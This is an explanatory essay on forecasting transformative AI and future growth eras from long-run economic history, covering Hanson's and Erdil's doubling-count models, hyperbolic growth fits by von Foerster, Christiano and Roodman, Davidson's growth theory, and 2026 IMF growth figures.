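To forecast the next transition, Hanson assumes that each era's growth and each speed-up are drawn from distributions that stay the same over time, so he can treat every past value as a sample of what could happen next. He also counts the evolution of animal brains as an earlier era, because the largest brains doubled in size about 16 times in the 550 million years since animals became common in the fossil record.

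With the four-curve fit, the present era would end in 1963, 2032 or 2066 if it brought as many doublings as one of the three stages before it, or in 2162 if it brought as many as brain growth. The economy would then double every 18 days, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up was repeated. The CES fit, which Hanson prefers, gives a much narrower range for the new doubling time, 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. It dates the transition to 2072 based on brain growth, but to 1976 or 1996 based on the two earlier economic eras, so by those two estimates the transition was already overdue when he wrote.

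He gets later dates from the same fit by counting only the industrial sector's doublings after it becomes dominant in 2020. The next transition would then come in 2067 or 2075, or in 2120 if brain growth is the guide. Choosing between two reasonable ways of counting the same doublings moves the date by about 80 years.

Hanson's forecasts also varied from one paper to another. In June 1998, he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that a faster era might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. That same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment, to derive a wait of about a century and a half. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of the growth-era paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, with a doubling time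 of days. According to Cold Takes, this is a reasonable best guess if the eras follow a regular pattern, but there is no very strong reason to think that they do.

Hanson illustrates how abrupt such a change could be. In his example, a new era with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first noticeably affects growth in 2041, raising that year's growth rate by about a twentieth. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

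Hanson tests both fits by using only data up to 1900 to predict the 20th century. Output grew 37-fold, while the four-curve fit predicts 35-fold growth and the CES fit 22-fold. The CES prediction is lower mainly because that fit puts the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. However, the industrial era was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted its arrival.

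A forecaster in 1730 would have had only the foraging era as a precedent. If farming had lasted for the same 8.7 doublings, it would have ended around 2780, more than a thousand years later than it did.

Hanson's preferred fit does badly on the years since 2000. It implies growth of about 5.7% a year by 2020, with the doubling time falling toward 6.3 years, but measured growth has stayed near 3%. DeLong's series multiplies modern income by four, which explains part of the gap, but spread over two centuries this adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year. If industry's true doubling time is closer to 23 years, the speed-up from farming was about 40-fold, and repeating one of the two past speed-ups would give a new doubling time between five weeks and seven months.

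### The chance that the present era ends

Hanson lists possible dates but gives no probabilities. Ege Erdil's *Phase transitions and AGI*, an entry in Metaculus' 2022 AI Progress Essay Contest, turns the same growth record into a probability distribution. Erdil defines transformative AI as a development in AI that triggers a new growth era. He first forecasts a broader event, the end of the present era from any cause.

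He takes 8.9 doublings for foraging and 7.5 for farming, and estimates that the industrial era has had about 10 so far. (In the May 2000 version of Hanson's paper, the first number comes from the CES fit and the second from the other one, but using either pair consistently would change their total by at most 0.2.)

Suppose that an era has the same small chance of ending in each doubling, and call this rate $\lambda$. The probability density for an era that lasts exactly $d$ doublings is $\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$. The two finished eras together contribute

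$$\lambda e^{-8.9\lambda} \times \lambda e^{-7.5\lambda} = \lambda^2 e^{-16.4\lambda}$$

The industrial era has not ended, so all we know is that it has survived 10 doublings, which has probability $e^{-10\lambda}$. Erdil's prior gives each value of $\lambda$ a weight of $1/\lambda$. This is the Jeffreys prior for someone who watches each era until it ends. (The version with $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ applies to someone who watches for a fixed amount of progress and counts the events.) Multiplying the three together and scaling the result so that it adds up to 1 gives

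$$26.4^2\, \lambda\, e^{-26.4\lambda}$$

The chance that the era survives at least $x$ further doublings is the average of $e^{-\lambda x}$ over this distribution:

$$\int_0^\infty 26.4^2\, \lambda\, e^{-26.4\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda x}\, d\lambda = \left(\frac{26.4}{26.4+x}\right)^2$$

The chance that the era survives two further doublings is 0.864, so the chance that it ends within them is about 14%, which matches Erdil's simulation. The chance of survival falls to one half at $x = 26.4(\sqrt 2 - 1)$, or about 10.9 doublings. At 3% annual growth, that many doublings would take about 250 years, and the chance that the era ends within 25 years is about 8%.

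Erdil also gives a quicker estimate of about 10% per doubling, with a median wait of seven doublings. The full calculation gives a longer wait because two endings in 26.4 doublings is a rate of only 7.6%, and because it accounts for the possibility that the true rate could be much lower.

The exponent in the formula is the number of finished eras. With an exponent of 1, it would be the usual formula for a flat prior and no past successes. Applied to Hanson's total, that version gives a chance of about 4% within 25 years. Counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions as successes therefore roughly doubles the forecast, but the forecast then covers any transition to a new growth era, whether or not AI causes it. Erdil thinks that if a transition happens in the next hundred years or so, AI has about a 65% chance of being the cause. Multiplying his 14% by this gives about a 9% chance of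 transformative AI within two doublings. If something else starts the new era, he expects AGI to follow soon afterwards, because a much faster economy would achieve in a few years what would ordinarily take much longer.

### A heavier tail

Erdil also tries a model in which very long eras are far more common. Instead of giving $D$, the number of doublings in an era, an exponential distribution, he gives $D + 1$ a Pareto distribution, the kind often used for the sizes of cities and fortunes. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential distribution, so the same derivation works with logarithms. The three eras contribute $\ln 9.9 + \ln 8.5 + \ln 11$, or about 6.83, and the chance of at least $x$ further doublings is

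$$\left(\frac{6.83}{6.83 + \ln\frac{11+x}{11}}\right)^2$$

The chance that the era ends within two doublings drops to about 5%, and the median rises from 11 further doublings to about 175. At 3% annual growth, 175 doublings would take about 4,100 years. In this model, the longer an era has lasted, the lower its chance of ending in the next doubling, even if the forecaster knows the exponent of the distribution.

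Erdil rejects these results because a doubling is already a logarithmic unit. Ten extra doublings multiply the economy by about a thousand, so a heavy tail in the number of doublings becomes an absurdly heavy tail in output. The formula gives about a one in four chance of more than 9,000 doublings in the present era, and Erdil asks whether that many are physically possible at all, let alone in a single era. Even the formula's median forecast has the economy growing by a factor of more than 10^50.

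This is a good reason to reject the Pareto model's long waits, but it does not fully support the exponential model, which gives a 10% chance of more than 57 further doublings, enough to make the economy over 100 quadrillion times larger. A forecaster who believes in physical limits should cut off the upper tails of both models.

It's also unclear how much of the tail probability we should assign to faster growth. Limits to growth would end the industrial era without starting a faster one, and the formula counts that as an ending too. Both finished eras ended in acceleration, so we can't use them to estimate how often an era ends in stagnation. Hanson makes his forecast conditional on faster growth being possible. Erdil's 14% needs the same condition to serve as a forecast of transformative AI.

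### A factor of six

Erdil uses the exponential model to argue against short timelines. A 14% chance that the era will end within two doublings is odds of about one to six. To raise that to even odds, the evidence has to be about six times as likely if the end is that close as it would be otherwise. Two doublings take about 40 years at the doubling time of roughly 20 years that he assumes.

Erdil compares this with a forecast from biological anchors, which Karnofsky summarizes as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055 and an 80% chance by 2100. Erdil accepts that the world looks most like what we would expect two to five doublings before a transition. But he objects that this is only the evidence, which a forecaster must still combine with a prior that favours a longer wait. By his formula, a 50% chance by 2055 would have required a factor of nearly eight when he wrote.

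The Metaculus essay calls a factor of six a stringent standard and finds that the evidence falls far short of it. But six is small compared with the factor of 3,000 that deBoer's prior would require. By MacAskill's reckoning, a clinical trial result that just reaches significance provides a factor of about three, so two independent results of that strength would be enough. Erdil's argument depends on the claim that forecasts based on the size of neural networks are too uncertain to provide even this much evidence, since they assume that a large enough model will perform difficult tasks and that this will quickly transform the economy. That was a judgement about the AI of early 2022, and the evidence has changed since then much more than the factor of six has.

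Erdil does not count the lack of visible acceleration as evidence against an early transition. He estimates that past transitions became visible in output less than half a doubling time in advance, which today would mean less than ten years. The cause would also have been hard to guess, since industry was not growing unusually fast in 1400.

Hanson is more hopeful about finding early signs outside total output. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He tentatively suggests that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists was the fast-growing sector that later set the pace for the whole economy. Erdil applies a similar test to the present and finds that AI research is the only serious candidate. But many sectors grow quickly for a while, and Hanson says almost all of them slow down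 once they are limited by the size of the rest of the economy.

### Two finished eras

One commenter on the essay objected that Hanson extrapolates from only two data points, whereas the futurist Ray Kurzweil at least has dozens for each of his technological trends. Erdil agreed that the evidence is scant, but replied that forecasting long-run growth requires some model, and the usual one, a constant average growth rate, fails badly over thousands of years. He thinks Kurzweil's trends are less relevant because they are about particular technologies and only loosely connected to changes in the economy.

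The calculation allows for the small sample. After two era endings in 26.4 doublings, the middle 80% of the distribution is 2% to 15% per doubling for $\lambda$ and 1.4 to 57 doublings for the remaining wait. The record is enough to show that a transition this century would not be bizarre, but it gives little indication of when to expect one.

The formula cannot account for mistakes about which events belong in the sample. The table shows how the forecast changes with the list of eras, under the exponential model and Erdil's prior. The 25-year column assumes 3% annual growth.

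| List of eras | Finished eras | Total doublings | Ends within 25 years | Ends within two doublings | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's count | 2 | 26.4 | 8% | 14% | 11 doublings |
| Foraging starts with half a million people | 2 | 20.8 | 10% | 17% | 9 doublings |
| Brain growth added as an era | 3 | 42.4 | 7% | 13% | 11 doublings |
| Hanson's 58-year stage counts as an era | 3 | 26.4 | 11% | 20% | 7 doublings |
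| Only one real break so far | 1 | 26.4 | 4% | 7% | 26 doublings |

The second row concerns the dating of the foraging era, which Erdil calls mysterious. He says it may have begun around 200,000 BCE instead of two million years ago. If the population was still 10,000 at that later date, the number of doublings would be the same. If it was already half a million, foraging lasted for only about 3.3 doublings, but the forecast still barely changes. The boundary between two eras does not matter, because moving it shifts doublings from one era to the other and leaves the total the same.

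The number of eras matters more, and it depends partly on how one chooses to fit the curve. Hanson's two fits describe the same data about equally well, but one has an extra stage. Counting that stage as an era raises the chance of a transition within two doublings by almost half, while treating the industrial revolution as a continuation of earlier growth cuts that chance in half.

### Whether the eras are real

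The evidence for steady growth among foragers is thin. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, argue that sustained progress was rare in the roughly 190,000 years between the first anatomically modern humans and the start of farming, and that climate affected population density more than new ways of getting food did. Hanson's two early data points could not show this pattern. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, wondered whether the estimates of early output had been made without assuming exponential growth.

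Long stagnation undermines Hanson's doubling time for foraging more than Erdil's method, which needs only the total growth between two transitions. But if populations repeatedly crashed and recovered, net doublings leave out those cycles. A population that halves and then regains its old size adds nothing to the count, although people had plenty of opportunities to invent farming in the meantime.

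The break between foraging and farming may also have been less sharp than the curve suggests. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* quotes a report on a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that contained many artifacts typical of much later sites. According to the report, many archaeologists now think that apparent revolutions reflect gaps in the record or responses to changing conditions. Such finds fit Hanson's model, in which a new sector grows unnoticed inside the old economy, but they make the transition harder to date.

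Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that adding up exponential curves has an odd implication: every later growth process was already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, each too small to detect. If the model is taken literally, a sector that doubled every 15 years and made up half the economy in 1903 would have been 440 doublings smaller in 4700 BC, far less than the output of one person. A new era must therefore begin at some point, and the fitted curves do not explain what starts it.

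Erdil conceded in the comments that his essay, which uses only the number of doublings, does not justify the word "phase". His confidence came from more detailed history, in which cities, lower birth rates and less authoritarian government arrived together with industry. He attributed the gradual industrial transition in the world data to countries industrializing at different times. After a long exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether a smooth curve fits better, he said the picture was less clear than he had thought.

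### A third transition

Even if both breaks were real, they may have little in common. The commenter who brought up Kurzweil also suggested that the word "phase" hides this possibility, and that two such transitions would then be no guide to a third. Erdil replied that he was not proposing a common mechanism. But his model still assumes that all three eras have the same rate of ending per doubling, and if they don't, we can learn little about the third from the first two.

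He suggested other candidates for the list, including the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion of animal species and the emergence of general intelligence, but left them out of the calculation because we know so little about them. World output cannot measure them, so including them would require a different unit of progress.

Erdil's own comparison from physics shows the difficulty. Aluminium gas condenses into a liquid as it cools, then freezes, and close to absolute zero becomes a superconductor. The first two transitions change its density, but the third changes how it conducts electricity. Someone who had watched only the density during the first two would have no reason to expect the third, and might not notice when it happened. Transformative AI avoids part of this problem, since by definition it must show up in output. That still leaves open whether the amount of growth before farming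 and industry helps predict when machines will be able to do most human work.

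## Growth whose doubling time changes

Forecasts that count doublings must also assume a future growth rate to yield a date. Erdil's median wait of 11 further doublings comes to about 250 years only if the world economy keeps growing at 3% a year. Growth sped up for most of recorded history but has slowed since about 1960, so future doublings could take more or less time than the last one.

### From doublings to dates

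Suppose the next doubling takes 20 years, and each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before it. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then the sum of a geometric series:

$$T = 20\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = 20 \times \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

When $r = 1$, the sum is simply $20n$.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings | All further doublings |
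|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 39 years | 40 years | 40 years |
| 0.7 times | 55 years | 65 years | 67 years |
| The same | 100 years | 200 years | no end date |
| 1.2 times | 149 years | 519 years | no end date |

With $r = 0.7$, the first five doublings take 20, 14, 9.8, 6.9 and 4.8 years. Each doubling takes 30% of the time remaining before year 67, so infinitely many fit into those 67 years. An infinite economy is impossible, so the doubling times must stop shrinking before then. With $r = 1.2$, the economy keeps doubling forever, but the tenth doubling takes 103 years.

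The choice of $r$ can matter as much to a forecast as the choice of prior. The world economy has doubled about 17.3 times since 300,000 BCE, so the flat prior gives a 22% chance of transformative AI within the next five doublings. Counting from 2026, the fifth doubling ends in 2081 if $r$ is 0.7, in 2126 if $r$ is 1, and in 2175 if $r$ is 1.2.

However, assuming $r = 0.7$ comes close to assuming the event being forecast. The sixth doubling would take only 3.4 years, which means growth of about 23% a year. By then, something would already have transformed the economy, whether or not it was AI.

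Growth models usually express the same idea with a smooth equation, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, $Q$:

$$\frac{\dot Q}{Q} = s\,Q^{B}$$

Here $s$ and $B$ are constants. Doubling $Q$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^B$, so each doubling takes $2^{-B}$ times as long as the last. If $B = 0$, growth is exponential. If $B$ is positive, growth is hyperbolic, and the solution is

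$$Q = \frac{C}{(t^* - t)^{1/B}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $t^*$ is the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve of this kind to world population. Biologists usually assume that a larger population grows more slowly, because its members compete for food and space. The three engineers argued that a larger human population might instead grow faster, because people can communicate and so act together against nature.

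They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and the typical error was about 7%. The result was

$$N = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(\text{years left})^{0.99}}$$

with the years counted to late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. Since the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles whenever half of the remaining time has passed. In 1960 the next doubling was due in about 33 years, and the one after it would take 17. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict the date to within 30 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Charlemagne to within 300, given the population figures of their times. They chose Friday, 13 November 2026 as the exact day, evidently as a joke, although they also used the result to argue for smaller families.

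According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. It was ahead only because it had outpaced the curve in the 1960s. Growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, but by 1994 the formula required 3%. For 2022 the formula predicted 37 billion people, when there were actually 8 billion.

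A total can therefore stay on a hyperbolic curve for decades after its growth has stopped accelerating, so it is better to look for a break in the growth rate. The curve was also bound to fail eventually, even if families had stayed large, because it required population growth of 10% a year by 2017, which is more than human biology allows.

### Christiano's table of doublings

World output kept accelerating for longer than income growth in the richest countries did. Paul Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* uses world output to forecast further acceleration. He lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0, using the version of DeLong's series that does not multiply modern income by four.

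| Doubling ended in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Up to the doubling that ended in 1975, each doubling took on average about 0.55 times as long as the one before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth rates in the same series as rising roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to $B = 1$ and doubling times that halve with each doubling.

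Christiano thinks acceleration will probably resume. In his illustration, a 20-year doubling ends in 2025 and is followed by doublings that take 10, 5, 2 and 1 years and then six months, with the last ending in June 2043. He says he has little idea whether the sequence will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, but he expects the economy to be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years. If the sequence started in 2025, the economy would immediately have to grow by about 7% a year.

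He also argues that this date matters more than the details of any particular technology. Someone in 10,000 BC who wanted to predict when space travel, a cure for a disease or automated fishing would arrive could have got the date right to within a few percent by predicting when the industrial revolution would happen. The economy in 10,000 BC was doubling about every 4,000 years, and "a few doublings from now" would have been a good guess.

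This guess works only if "a few doublings" means a few times the current doubling time. Population alone doubled more than eight times between 10,000 BC and 1890, and eight doublings of 4,000 years each would have lasted until about AD 22,000. The guess works because the doublings got shorter. If each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before, the time left before the end date is the current doubling time divided by $1 - r$, which is twice the doubling time if $r = 0.5$ and about 3.3 times if $r = 0.7$. For a current doubling time of 20 years, this gives 40 to 67 years, in the middle of Christiano's range.

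### Roodman's model

Roodman built a more rigorous version of this argument, which he explains in a post for Open Philanthropy. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of 1.6 billion dollars at 1990 prices, the output of 4 million people living on 400 dollars a year each. It ends in 2019 at 73.6 trillion dollars. He estimates that $B$ is about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the one before.

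A smooth curve cannot represent plagues, wars or the fall of Rome, so Roodman adds random shocks, using mathematics that economists also use to price stock options. A shock in one century affects growth in all later ones, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. He ran the fitted model many times from 10,000 BCE to produce alternative histories. In one of the twenty he plots, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. The median date of the explosion is 1527.

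In Roodman's fitted model, starting from the actual output of 2019, the median date at which gross world product reaches infinity is 2047, plus or minus 16 years for the uncertainty in that estimate. The explosion is practically certain in the model, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible.

He then tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and checking where the next figure fell in the range of its predictions. If the model were right, these figures would be spread evenly across the range. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than expected from earlier history.

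The gap has widened since 2019. On a smooth curve with $B = 0.55$ that reaches infinity in 2047, GWP should have risen by about 55% between 2019 and 2025, but by the World Bank's figures it rose by about 18%. If we keep the curve's parameters but restart it from 2025 output, the date at which it reaches infinity moves from 2047 to about 2050. If GWP grows at 3% a year, that date moves later by more than half a year each year.

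Roodman treats his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate beyond a certain range, because something it leaves out becomes important. For example, inventions take time to spread, so growth comes in steps of finite length. When he adds natural resources that economic activity depletes, his simulated economy explodes and then collapses. He sees the model as evidence that the human economy is unstable and could either surge or shrink.

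### Kokotajlo's date for transformative AI

Infinite GWP is a poor definition of transformative AI, so Kokotajlo used Ajeya Cotra's definition when he derived a date from Roodman's model. Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, so that output more than doubles within four years of the software's development.

Kokotajlo used a ruler on Roodman's graph to estimate that GWP on the median path reaches ten times its 2019 level in about 2040. The last doubling before that date starts in about 2037, which he took as his median date for transformative AI. The smooth curve gives nearly the same answer, with a three-year doubling that begins in mid-2037. About a fifth of the simulated paths are close to infinite by 2040 and a tenth by 2037. Working back from these, he very tentatively gets a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030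 and a 10% chance by 2027.

The same model thus gives a different median date for each of three events. The median is 2037 for transformative AI in Cotra's sense and 2047 for infinite output. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports a median of 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065, for the first year in which GWP grows by more than 30%.

Kokotajlo advises against using his date as a forecast. He prefers methods that draw on more information about AI, and thinks the exercise is mainly useful for countering the claim that transformative AI would break with all historical trends. For the past few decades, the model's explosion date has also stayed a few decades away, so he would move the median considerably later and widen the range. Restarting the smooth curve from 2025 output already moves its date from 2037 to about 2041.

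### Has growth peaked?

The main evidence against Christiano is in his own table, where the shortest doubling ended in 1975, the next took longer, and the one after that had already passed 20 years when he wrote. In a comment on *Hyperbolic growth*, Magnus Vinding argues that the highest growth rates in history may be behind us. By his figures, the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 but by only about 3.5% a year three doublings later. In the past, he says, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations. He also cites long-range projections by the accounting firm PwC and the OECD that growth will keep declining until the middle of the century.

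The six decades of slowdown contain about as many doublings as the period from the year 0 to 1765. The slowdown is easy to dismiss as a pause because it takes up a small part of the record in calendar years, but a forecaster who counts doublings to make the acceleration look regular has to measure the slowdown in doublings too.

Christiano admits in the post that extending the long-run curve is speculative, but he considers it less speculative than extending 40 years of slowing growth, which he thinks feels like common sense only because we have lived through it. He also points out that about half of history, measured in doublings, falls in the periods of rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so fast and slow acceleration are both fairly common. Neither argument settles much without an explanation of the slowdown. Vinding's claim that the slowdown has no precedent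 also relies on ancient and medieval data, which may be too poor to show whether similar slowdowns happened before.

### Was there ever a steady acceleration?

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tests the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. He finds very little support for it. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book, and the best archaeological data fit the claim rather badly. Garfinkel accepts that the growth rate rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well.

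Roodman objected that Garfinkel was testing whether $B$ equals 1, when any value above 0 gives a finite end date. Garfinkel also estimated $B$ from population data up to 1700, with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5. This means each doubling could have taken from 0.7 to 1.15 times as long as the last. The data are therefore consistent with acceleration, steady growth or a gradual slowdown, and Garfinkel does not trust them in any case.

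Christiano agreed about the data and gave an example of how much depends on a few guesses. If the world economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, growth at the same rate since 10,000 BC would have multiplied it by 13,000 before the year 0. Starting from 4 million people, that would mean 52 billion in Roman times, so growth must have been slower before then. But if population in the year 0 was higher than the usual estimates and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase and about 400 million people. That is not absurd, so the evidence for acceleration before 1500 disappears.

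However, Christiano did not think this should change anyone's mind very much. Discarding the medieval figures also removes some of the evidence against smooth acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than a hyperbolic curve implies. The data after 1500 are better and show the growth rate rising century by century. He also considered continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis, because a series of separate exponential eras needs more parameters, each of which can be adjusted to fit the record. Garfinkel answered that growth would also rise after 1500 during a transition lasting several centuries, so those data do not distinguish between the two hypotheses. Cold Takes calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

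Christiano had a similar dispute with Erdil over *Phase transitions and AGI*. Erdil asked how a hyperbolic curve could explain two centuries of roughly constant growth in income per person in Britain and the United States. Christiano replied that British growth had accelerated. Income per person rose from 2,300 pounds in 1800 to 4,900 in 1900 and 24,400 in 2000, so it grew more than twice as fast in the second century as in the first. A hyperbolic model would have predicted about a fourfold acceleration, and Christiano conceded that such models also fail to predict the slowdown since 1960.

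He then cited estimates of Britain's total output, which grew by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781 and by about 2% from then until the early 20th century. At 0.6% an economy doubles in a little over a century, while other farming societies took more than a thousand years. Growth also rose within each period, from about 1% a year around 1781 to more than 3% at times in the 20th century, so it was hard to say when the new era was supposed to have begun.

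Erdil had dated the start of the transition to the first half of the 17th century, partly because of a sharp break in British income per person around the middle of that century. He now noticed that the break does not appear in total output and coincides with the English Civil War, which may have distorted the figures. He conceded that the British data are evidence against his model and in favour of a smoother one, such as hyperbolic growth.

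Erdil still would not trust a hyperbolic model to predict sudden acceleration over the next 50 or 100 years, even if it fitted past growth better on average. Most of a model's score comes from ordinary periods, but a forecaster of transformative AI cares about the rare exceptions. Christiano answered that there was at most one such exception in history, known mostly from guesses about early populations, so the record can hardly show which model predicts exceptions better. Erdil counted two, the transitions to farming and to industry.

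### Why acceleration stopped

Davidson offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and its end. An input is "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in new ones. For most of history, workers were accumulable too, which produced the cycle of workers, ideas and output in Kremer's model.

A numerical example from Open Philanthropy shows why this cycle speeds up growth. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large and adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, from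 4 to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation. If technology had stayed the same, output would only have doubled each generation.

In the developed countries this cycle ended around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population. Capital and technology still reinforced each other, but Davidson thinks this was not enough to keep growth accelerating when extra output no longer increased the number of workers. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. World output kept accelerating until the 1960s, probably because population was still growing quickly in poorer countries and some of them had begun to catch up.

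The acceleration might instead have ended because ideas became much harder to find in the 20th century, but Davidson found this less likely. In several growth models, output would have kept accelerating despite the measured decline in research productivity if population had still risen with output. In the same models, the fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. But he is uncertain, partly because economists have little good evidence for choosing between growth models.

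If Davidson is right, AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers. He imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job a person can, at lower cost. Output could then be used to add labour directly, and faster than it ever could through births. The cycle of ideas, output and workers would start again, with robots replacing people.

If AI automated only a fixed set of tasks, growth would rise for a while and then fall back. To prevent this, automation has to keep spreading through production and research, and a single essential task that only humans can do might hold back the whole economy. Regulation, slow physical experiments and scarce materials could also limit growth. Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that such bottlenecks would prevent growth of 30% a year. He takes 30% seriously even though it would be unprecedented, because growth of 0.3% in 1400 and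 3% in the early 20th century was also unprecedented at the time.

He thinks there is more than a 10% chance that growth will exceed 30% a year by 2100. This combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one in three that it raises growth this much. By contrast, the economists in the survey he cites all thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, although nobody had asked them about advanced AI.

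Without such AI, Davidson thinks growth will most likely slow down along with population growth, which corresponds to an $r$ above 1.

His account also undermines the use of shrinking doubling times to predict when transformative AI will arrive. If acceleration resumes only once AI can replace workers, the shorter doublings are a result of transformative AI, and a forecaster who assumes them in advance is reasoning in a circle. Until then, doublings should take about as long as they do now or longer, and five will take a century or more. One or two could be shorter, though, if AI automates a growing share of work before it transforms the economy.

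### Growth in 2026

No such shortening is visible in world output so far. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At these rates output doubles every 20 to 23 years. If the 10-year doubling in Christiano's earliest sequence had begun in 2025, the economy would grow by 15% between 2025 and 2027, whereas the Fund expects less than 7%.

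AI already affects these figures, but mainly through spending on chips, data centres and power stations, which has helped to offset the damage from war in the Middle East and high oil prices. According to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*, the Fund describes growth as shifting towards countries that gain from demand for AI, rather than the world economy simply slowing or accelerating. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* reports a forecast of 10.7% growth for Taiwan in 2026, a pace that would double its economy in seven years. The forecast for the United States is only 2.3%, partly because it imports so much of its AI equipment.

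An investment boom of this kind differs from Davidson's cycle because building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction whether or not the AI inside it ever does useful work. For growth to accelerate, AI systems would have to replace enough labour that the extra output paid for still more of them. The Fund says the investment is running ahead of any widespread improvement in productivity and warns that companies could cut spending sharply if AI disappoints. In one of its scenarios, American share prices drop 20% and global growth falls 1.1% below the main forecast by 2028.

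Ordinary growth today is still only weak evidence about the 2030s. Davidson saw no sign of acceleration in economic data, and took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years of 2021, but not beyond. Such data may not justify doubt even that far ahead. In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano described an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later it adds 10. If it doubled every year, it would have made up less than 1% of output four years earlier, too little to notice in figures for the whole world.

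## Counting AI research effort and computing power

A sector that small is invisible in world output, but the effort that goes into building AI is easier to observe. Davidson forecasts AGI and counts this effort in two ways, by the work of AI researchers and by the computing power they use.

### Replacing Laplace's even odds

Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 when applied to the years since 1956. Davidson rejects this figure because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which implies a 91% chance within the first ten. This early optimism carries over to later forecasts, because the rule treats the past years without AGI as the only reason to doubt that it will arrive next year. The rule ignores another reason that was already available in 1956, which is that ambitious research projects rarely succeed immediately.

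His own framework has four inputs: the start date, the definition of a trial, the first-trial probability, and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success.

Suppose the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes. The forecaster then starts as if $v$ of $vN$ imaginary trials had succeeded. After $n$ real failures, successes make up $v/(vN+n)$ of all trials, real and imaginary, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

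$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Davidson's preferred values for calendar years are a first-trial probability of 1/300, a start date of 1956 and one virtual success. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/364. Each further failure adds one to the denominator, and the chance of sixteen more failures is

$$\frac{363}{364} \times \frac{364}{365} \times \dots \times \frac{378}{379} = \frac{363}{379}$$

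This leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, about a fifth of Laplace's figure.

Laplace's rule would give the same 4.2% if the record of failure had begun in 1658, so a low first-trial probability works like a long history of failed attempts. It also makes real failures less informative. In 1956, a forecaster with these inputs would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2255, so 64 years without it would hardly have surprised them.

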